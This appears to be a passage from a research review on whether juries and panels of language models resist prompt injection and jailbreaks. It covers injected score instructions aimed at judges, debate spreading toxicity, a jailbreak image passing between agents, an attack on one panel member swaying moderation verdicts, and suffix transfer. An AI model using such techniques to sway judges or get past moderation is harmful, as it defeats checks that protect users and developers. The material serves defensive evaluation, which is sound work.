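We can therefore learn little from these experiments about an attacker who can test drafts on the jury itself. A student who receives a mark for every draft could keep the changes that raise the mark, without knowing which judges are on the jury. Such an attacker would look for text that works on most of the judges at once, so the success rates of 19% and 27% may be too low for a jury that anyone can query repeatedly.

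Text tuned to one judge often worked on another. The table shows how often the adaptive attack transferred.

| Attack developed on | Success on open models | Success on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| An open model | 58.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 52.1% | 31.8% |

Across all four attacks, transfer rates between open models ranged from 50.5% to 62.6%. Voting in a jury of only these models would therefore help little or even make matters worse. The attacks fooled the commercial judges less often, so including them would have improved a jury even if they had failed on the same kinds of text as the open models.

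These transfer rates do not show how often two judges were fooled by the same text. The three fixed attacks, which were not tuned to any judge, transferred between open models at rates of 62.6%, 50.5% and 61.0%. Their average success rates when aimed directly at those models were almost identical, at 61.4%, 50.6% and 61.0%. According to the paper, the transfer tests used attacks that had already fooled one judge. If so, fooling one open judge made a text no more likely to fool another, as would be expected if the judges failed independently.

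But the transfer results between commercial and open models do not fit this reading. The simplest attack transferred from the commercial judges to the open ones only 45.3% of the time, well below its average of 61.4% on the open judges. This would mean that a text that fooled GPT-4 was less likely than usual to fool Gemma, which is hard to believe. A record of which judges each text fooled would settle the question.

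### The measured juries and the two limits

If we assume that the five-member jury consisted of the five judges tested alone, we can still compare its results with the arithmetic for judges that fail independently. Taking the attacks' success rates against each judge at face value, the simplest attack would fool the majority 49% of the time and the adaptive attack 66%. The measured rates were 18.7% and 26.8%.

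As the thesis recognises, Condorcet's theorem cannot explain such a good result, because the adaptive attack fooled each of the open judges more than half the time. The thesis suggests instead that judges with different architectures fail on different texts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because once the success rate exceeds one half, independent failures make the attack more likely to fool a majority than a single judge. The text must also have fooled most of the jury's members less often than it did when they were the direct target. This could have happened if the adaptive attack transferred only partially from the targeted judge to the others.

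But it cannot explain the result for the simplest attack, because every judge read the same fixed text whether it worked alone or on a jury. More likely, the two sets of figures count different things. For single judges, a two-point change in a score counted as a successful attack even if the verdict stayed the same. If the jury's result counts only changed decisions, it should be compared with how often each single judge changed its verdict.

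The next table makes this comparison for the two fixed attacks that have verdict figures for all five judges. The last column shows the case where any text that fools one judge also fools every more vulnerable judge, so the majority is fooled whenever the third most vulnerable judge is.

| Attack | Calculated, independent failures | Measured, five judges | Calculated, fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
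| Simplest fixed attack | 15% | 18.7% | 29% |
| Most successful fixed attack | 19% | 22.5% | 30% |

On this reading, the judges failed almost independently. This is much better than for honest errors, where Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two. But the margin of error is five or six points, so the true rates could be halfway to fully shared failure. The calculation also depends on two guesses, about which models were on the jury and how the researchers counted success. The published results are therefore compatible with independent failure but don't establish it.

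### A contest that rewarded disagreement

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, ran a public one called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", which drew many entrants. They submitted short essays, several judge models scored them, and entries did better the more the judges disagreed. According to Maloyan and Namiot, nearly all the effective entries included instructions to the judges on what score to give, and the winner's contest score was 30.010. They do not explain the scale, so we cannot convert this number into a share of judges fooled.

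Making judges disagree is also a different aim from winning over most of them. Suppose three judges score an essay from 0 to 9. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 are just as spread out as 9, 0 and 0, but the median is 9 in the first case and 0 in the second. An injection that made all three judges award a 9 would be ideal for a dishonest student but would produce no disagreement. The contest therefore encouraged entrants to look for texts that fool some judges and not others. Their success shows that judges can respond very differently to the same injection. This is encouraging for mixed juries, but the results are only weak evidence of how hard it is to fool most of the judges at once.

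### Wider tests of judge models

Other assessments have tested many more attacks, though mostly on judges working alone. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. In its main test, four judges assessed deliberately poor translations. The same attack was the most effective against all four judges on all three of the study's measures, so an attacker could choose the best attack without knowing which of these models were on the jury.

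That attack raised scores in 94.6% of cases. The figure is high partly because any increase, however small, counted as a success if it exceeded the change in the text's measured quality. In comparisons, the judges failed to choose the better translation 51.1% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so a jury of such judges would gain nothing from voting. The study does not report how often the same translation fooled several judges, so they may be weak to the same kind of attack without failing on the same translations.

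Attacks tuned on another model's inner workings transferred poorly, and on average they did not inflate the four judges' scores once changes in quality were accounted for. Attacks that search for a universal phrase had the same problem. Raina and colleagues used this kind of attack in 2024 and found strong transfer for some kinds of scoring, but that result may not extend to other judges and tasks.

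How much a jury could help depends on the task. Averaged over three attacks, the four judges failed to prefer the better answer 69.6% of the time for text summaries and 74.0% for code summaries. If a text fools each judge 70% of the time, a majority vote of five independent judges fails 84% of the time. In mathematics, the average failure rate was about 30%, but it ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5 7B to 60.0% for Mistral 7B. A developer who knew these figures would do better to use Qwen alone than to add several judges like Mistral that could outvote it.

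It would be hard to guess in advance which judge is robust. Li, Xu and colleagues compared ten models and found that no family resisted every attack, and that neither reasoning models nor otherwise stronger models had a consistent advantage. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained specifically for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate, while GPT-4o had the smallest increase in scores.

The study also tested an alternative that needs less computation than a jury, in which one additional model checks each text for signs of an attack before the judge reads it. On translations, this reduced the attack success rate from about 60% to 27%, but the checker also rejected a third of the honest texts. A jury does not reject honest texts in this way, although it may leave some undecided.

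Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a commercial judge from Alibaba's cloud service. Ready-made attacks had little effect on it, but attacks that the researchers had optimised further got past its defences and changed its scores. The test involved only one judge, but it gives reason to doubt that a jury that resists ready-made attacks would also resist attacks adapted to it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four judge models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The attacks targeted the chatbot rather than the judges, but they often produced unusual answers that were hard to classify. Measured against human labels for 6,642 answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

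The test was unusually difficult because it included only answers that a fifth judge had already labelled harmful. People considered just 1,437 of them harmful, so that judge had been wrong about more than three quarters of the sample. Obvious refusals, which any judge would classify correctly, were mostly missing. The difficult answers are the ones that matter for a jury, because its other members are supposed to correct one judge's mistakes. Judges that are right about such answers only about half the time cannot do this reliably by voting, even if they err independently.

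## Jailbreaks shown to every member of a group

A jailbreak is meant to get an answer that models should refuse, whereas an injection aimed at a jury is meant to change its verdict. If several models discuss a dangerous request before they answer it, the cautious ones might persuade the others not to give a harmful answer, or one harmful answer might spread to the rest.

### Debate on prompts that had already worked

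In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested both possibilities in debates between two members. They chose 100 opening messages from some of the most successful attacks that people had carried out on Anthropic's models. The debates followed Du and colleagues' procedure, with two rounds of revision.

The researchers told some members to be harmless, gave others neutral instructions and set others up to produce harmful text. One of the models was an "uncensored" Llama 2, which its developer had trained on unfiltered conversations so that it would refuse less. The main measure was a toxicity score from 0 to 1, a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is offensive. The comparison method was self-correction, in which a model checks and restates its own answer without a partner.

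| Member | Partner | Toxicity before | Toxicity after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama 2, set to be harmful | None (self-correction) | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Uncensored Llama 2, set to be harmful | Llama 2 Chat, told to be harmless | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Uncensored Llama 2, set to be harmful | A copy told to be harmless | 0.621 | 0.435 |
| Uncensored Llama 2, set to be harmful | Another harmful copy | 0.619 | 0.519 to 0.532 |
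| Llama 2 without chat training | None (self-correction) | 0.552 | 0.405 |
| Llama 2 without chat training | Llama 2 Chat, told to be harmless | 0.570 | 0.427 |
| Llama 2 Chat, told to be harmless | Uncensored Llama 2, set to be harmful | 0.279 | 0.358 |

The harmful member's score fell about twice as far with a harmless partner as in self-correction. A second harmful member added nothing to the drop from self-correction, and the Llama 2 without chat training also gained nothing from a partner. The extra improvement therefore seems to come from reading a harmless model's answers rather than from discussion itself.

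The harmless partner became more toxic. That pair's average toxicity score fell from 0.450 to 0.392, but Llama 2 Chat scored 0.273 when it answered alone. A developer who already has a model that resists these prompts would get less toxic answers by using it alone.

To compare how much each member influenced the other, the researchers fixed one member's answers and let only the other revise for five rounds. The harmful member's answers shifted more than the harmless member's, mostly in the first two rounds.

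An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, behaved differently. When a copy with neutral instructions debated a copy set to be harmful, the neutral copy's toxicity score rose from 0.198 to 0.671, and the harmful copy's rose from 0.672 to 0.826. One harmful member can therefore make an ordinary one more toxic, at least when the ordinary one has no explicit instruction to be harmless. Chern and colleagues suggest that the uncensored Llama may have kept some of its safety training, which would explain why two harmful copies of it did not make each other worse.

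The OpenAI results are also less consistent. A harmless text-davinci-003 scored 0.405 before self-correction but about 0.22 before debate, although both scores are for a first answer it gave alone. After two rounds, it scored 0.231 with self-correction, while two harmless copies in a debate scored 0.201 and 0.254, so there is no sign that debate worked better for this model.

An answer can get a lower toxicity score without being a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a member first answered a request for help with a crime by listing options and resources. After reading its partner's refusal, it gave a less harmful answer that dropped the list and warned about prison but still offered to help. The score can also miss harm entirely, because useful instructions for a crime may contain no offensive language.

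A 2025 study found that debate systems could be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than single models. One possible reason is that debate asks each member to use the others' answers to improve its own. If one member gives a partial answer to a dangerous request, the next can correct its mistakes and fill in its gaps. A member that would have refused the request may also treat it as acceptable once a peer has answered it. The rising toxicity scores of the two text-davinci-003 copies fit this explanation, but they don't measure whether the answers became more detailed.

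### One image against two model families

A group that mixes model families should be safer if a jailbreak that works on one family fails on another. An experiment in *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to show that mixing doesn't help. Half of its 256 simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, two models that read both images and text. An altered image made almost all the agents of both kinds produce harmful text that the attacker had chosen.

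These agents chatted in random pairs and did not vote. In each round, one agent in each pair asked a question about an image from its own album, and the other agent answered and added the image to its album. The attacker placed the altered image in one album, and the agents passed it on, so they did not all see it at once.

The researchers built the image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, so the experiment shows that one image can defeat models from two families when the attacker has access to both. It doesn't show that an image built on LLaVA alone would have worked on InstructBLIP, as an attacker who didn't know the second model would need. Differences between families may make it harder to find an image that works on every model in a group, but an attacker who can test images on all of them doesn't need an image built on one model to transfer to the others.

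Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those for infectious diseases. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round because newer images have pushed it out of the album. The number of pairs is half the number of agents, so the share of carriers changes in each round by

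βc(1 − c) / 2 − γc.

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the image eventually disappears. For example, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, the share settles at 75%.

We can extend this formula to a mixed group in which half of the agents belong to a family that never carries the image. Only the other half can catch it, so 1 − c becomes 0.5 − c, and the share of carriers settles at 0.5 − 2γ/β. With the same numbers, that is 25% of all agents. Half of the vulnerable agents would be carriers, instead of three quarters, because the image would reach them less often.

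This protection depends on the resistant agents not passing the image on. In the simulation, every agent used the same component, CLIP, to choose images from its album, whichever language model it ran on. In some failed attacks on groups with only one model, the image kept spreading even though the agents carrying it rarely produced the harmful text. Agents that are immune to a jailbreak could also pass it to agents that are not, so a developer would have to vary the shared components as well as the language models.

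### An attacker who knows one member

Attackers often know less than this. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to one member of a panel and no knowledge of the others. The panel judged whether requests were harmful or safe, and the attacker added text to 48 harmful requests to get the panel to call them safe. The attack succeeded on a two-member panel if both members answered "safe", and on a larger panel if a majority did so after the discussion.

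The next table shows the attack's success rate (%) against two-member panels. Each row is the model the attacker knew, and each column is the other member.

| Known member | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 88 | 44 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 100 | 6 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Vicuna | 57 | 63 | 80 | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2 | 58 | 97 | 8 | 99 | 20 | 15 |
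| Mistral | 78 | 97 | 13 | 62 | 100 | 27 |
| Guanaco | 71 | 75 | 8 | 52 | 21 | 98 |

The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average when both members were the same model and 34% when they were different models. A different second member therefore helped, but the benefit depended heavily on which model it was, ranging from nearly complete protection to almost none. When the attacker knew a different model, the attack succeeded against Llama 3 in 44% to 97% of attempts and against Vicuna in 6% to 14%.

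Shared ancestry between models was a poor predictor of whether an attack would succeed. Vicuna derives from Llama 2, yet the attack on Llama 2 rarely succeeded when Vicuna was the second member. The attack on Mistral nearly always succeeded when Llama 3 was the second member, although the two models come from different companies.

Vicuna's resistance also depended on the task. When the panel of Qwen2 and Vicuna classified film reviews as positive or negative, an attack on Qwen2 made the panel give the wrong label 88% of the time, compared with a success rate of 8% on harmful requests. When Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral replaced Vicuna, the attack on film reviews succeeded every time. A developer who picks a second model because it resisted attacks on one task may get little protection on another.

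These figures count only cases where both members agreed that a harmful request was safe. Liu and colleagues also counted every case in which the panel failed to reach the correct verdict, which raises the attack's success rate against Qwen2 and Llama 2 from 58% to 95%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a system that blocks any request its moderators cannot agree on, and the higher figure for a system that lets such requests through.

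### Larger panels

Liu and colleagues then added more members to panels in which the attacker knew only Qwen2. The other members were all copies of Llama 3 in one series and different models in the other.

| Panel size | Success when the others were copies of Llama 3 | Success when the others were different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% (Llama 3, Llama 2); 37% (Llama 3, Guanaco); 7% (Guanaco, Vicuna) |
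| 4 | 55% | 15% (Llama 3, Llama 2, Vicuna) |
| 6 | 35% | 14% (all five other models) |
| 11 | 22% | |
| 21 | 14% | |
| 51 | 11% | |
| 101 | 9% | |

The choice of members mattered more than the number of different models. A panel of six different models resisted the attack as well as a panel of Qwen2 and twenty copies of Llama 3. This resistance may not come from mixing families, because the mixed panels also contained the two models that resisted best as second members. Qwen2 with Guanaco and Vicuna did better than all six models together, and replacing one of two Llama 3 copies with Llama 2 changed nothing.

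With 101 members, the attack still succeeded 9% of the time. A majority of 101 is 51, so in those cases at least 50 copies of Llama 3 must have called the harmful request safe. Adding copies evidently does not remove the errors they share.

Larger panels were easier to attack when the known model's share of the panel stayed the same. In one test, the attack was built on Llama 2, which made up a third of each panel, alongside Llama 3 and Vicuna. The attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against panels of three and 72.5% against panels of fifteen. This matches the earlier arithmetic for votes, in which adding members helps the attacker once an attack fools most of them.

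It is hard to tell how much of this is transfer, because the other members may have given way either to the added text or to the known member's arguments, as honest members do when a corrupted one argues for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues describe the text as a way to manipulate the known member, which then influences the rest through discussion. There is some evidence that discussion mattered, since an attack prepared for discussion succeeded against Qwen2 and Llama 3 in 97% of attempts, compared with 73% for one that ignored it.

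The attack could work without good arguments from the members. Ten people read 48 of the answers produced under attack, and almost none of the readers accepted the claim that a harmful request was safe. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, they agreed with the wrong answers nearly 30% of the time.

Other tests varied how many members the attacker knew. Against Qwen2 and Llama 2, attacks succeeded 58% of the time when the attacker knew only Qwen2 and 62% when it knew both, a difference within the margin of error. An attacker who knew neither member succeeded only 4% to 6% of the time, but those panels paired Llama 3 with Vicuna or Guanaco, two models that usually resisted even when the attacker knew the other member. The low rates may therefore be due to the choice of models as much as to the attacker not knowing the members.

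Asking each member to check its own answer before the discussion gave little protection. The jailbreak success rate fell from 97% to 85% against Qwen2 and Llama 3, but rose from 8% to 15% against Qwen2 and Vicuna.

### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Experiments on single models show transfer more clearly, because no discussion affects the result. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, produced 10,000 attack texts for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Whether a text worked elsewhere depended on the model, the request and the text. Many different texts could easily get some requests past a model. Some texts also worked on many requests, occasionally after failing on the one they were meant for.

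Jailbreak texts from Llama 3.2, the more resistant of two models, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than texts from Qwen did to Llama. The transfer rate in one direction between two model families is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the other.

A model's internal activity is part of the explanation. Subtracting the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Requests that produce only weak activity in this direction are easier to get answered, and attack texts that push the activity strongly the other way transfer more often. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly, so a developer can't assume that a model that refuses one request under attack will refuse a similar one.

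Ball and colleagues count Vicuna among the models that are easy to jailbreak, although it was the most resistant second member in the moderation panels. The two experiments used different sizes of Vicuna and also tested different abilities. A model may correctly label a request as harmful and still answer the same request when a user makes it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models in *JailBound*. They built attacks on Qwen2.5 14B and tried them unchanged on other models. For open models, they also built attacks directly on the target. The next table shows how often each kind succeeded, averaged over two variants of the attack. The second column gives the success rate of the starting prompts, which were already jailbreak attempts.

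| Target | Starting prompts | Attack built on Qwen2.5 14B | Attack built on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 20.8% | |
| GPT-4.1 | | 29.5% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 36.2% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Yi 6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

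The attack's success rate varied almost threefold across the target models, and model family does not explain which targets were more vulnerable. The attack worked most often on Qwen3.5 9B, but it worked less often on Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same generation as the source model, than on Gemma, Mistral or Yi.

Some of the differences in success rates between targets existed before the attack was transferred, since Qwen3.5 and Yi were already the most vulnerable to the starting prompts. If the rates are comparable, building the attack on Qwen2.5 14B raised success by 20 to 28 percentage points on every open model in the table, with the two Qwen models in the middle of that range.

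For most of the open models, an attack developed without any use of the target did almost as well as one developed with full access to it. It scored at most 13 points lower, and on Mistral it scored slightly higher. Keeping the membership of a panel of small open models secret would therefore offer little protection.

The three commercial models resisted better. Wu and colleagues mention filters around the models, model size and safety training as possible reasons but do not separate their effects. If a filter is responsible, the protection is part of the company's service and could change even if the model does not.

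The attack that works best on the models it was built on does not always transfer best to others. Of the two variants, the one that worked better on the models it was built on did worse on every target in the transfer test. Developers who test their panel only with the strongest attack on one member may therefore underestimate the risk to the others.

### Why transfer rates do not give the panel's risk

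Suppose a developer combines the three commercial models into a system that answers a request only if at least two of them are willing. The attack works on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20.8% of attempts, on GPT-4.1 in 29.5% and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.2%. These averages are not enough to tell whether the same texts work on all three models, so the table shows the outcomes that are possible given the averages.

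| How the successful texts overlap | At least two models comply | All three comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each successful text works on only one model | 0% | 0% |
| The models fail independently | 20% | 2% |
| Every text that works on a more resistant model also works on the less resistant ones | 30% | 21% |
| Each successful text works on exactly two models | 43% | 0% |

With the same three transfer rates, the majority could comply with anywhere from none to 43% of the attacks. The extreme cases are unlikely, but the two in the middle are plausible and still differ widely. Even if the models fail independently, the majority is only about one percentage point safer than Claude alone. If they tend to fail on the same texts, the majority is less safe than Claude alone.

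The last column suggests that refusing whenever any member refuses is a better rule for dangerous requests. A panel using this rule is never less safe than its most resistant member, whatever the overlap. But it also refuses every harmless request that any member mistakenly refuses, and one corrupted member could block everything.

The results of Ball and colleagues give a reason to expect some overlap. If the requests that easily get past one model also easily get past others, the models will fail together more often than independent models would. Suppose half of the requests are easy, each with a 60% chance of getting past each of three models, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each model then fails on 35% of requests overall. If their failures were independent across all requests, a majority would fail on 28%. Because the same requests are easy for all three, a majority fails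 on 34%. The vote therefore offers almost no more protection than a single model, even though the models fail independently on any given request.

### Misspelled questions and up to 25 votes

An input can mislead a whole panel even if it contains no hidden instruction or dangerous request. *More Agents Helps but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) added stray punctuation or typing errors to mathematics questions from four sets and gave them to panels of 1 to 25 voting agents. It tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

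More votes made the answers more accurate. Most of the improvement came between one and five agents, with little beyond ten. But panels of every size were less accurate on the altered questions than on the clean ones. Heavier punctuation noise lowered accuracy more, and human-like typing errors lowered it the most, even with many agents.

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model's most common answer is right for 80 of 100 clean questions, but for only 70 when the same questions contain typing errors. A large enough vote will then get 80 right without the errors and 70 with them, and more attempts will not close the gap.

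An attacker can deliberately exploit the same limit with a jailbreak that makes the harmful answer the most likely one. Typing errors are easier to deal with, since a developer could correct the spelling before any model answers. That would address the shared cause of the mistakes, which extra votes don't change.
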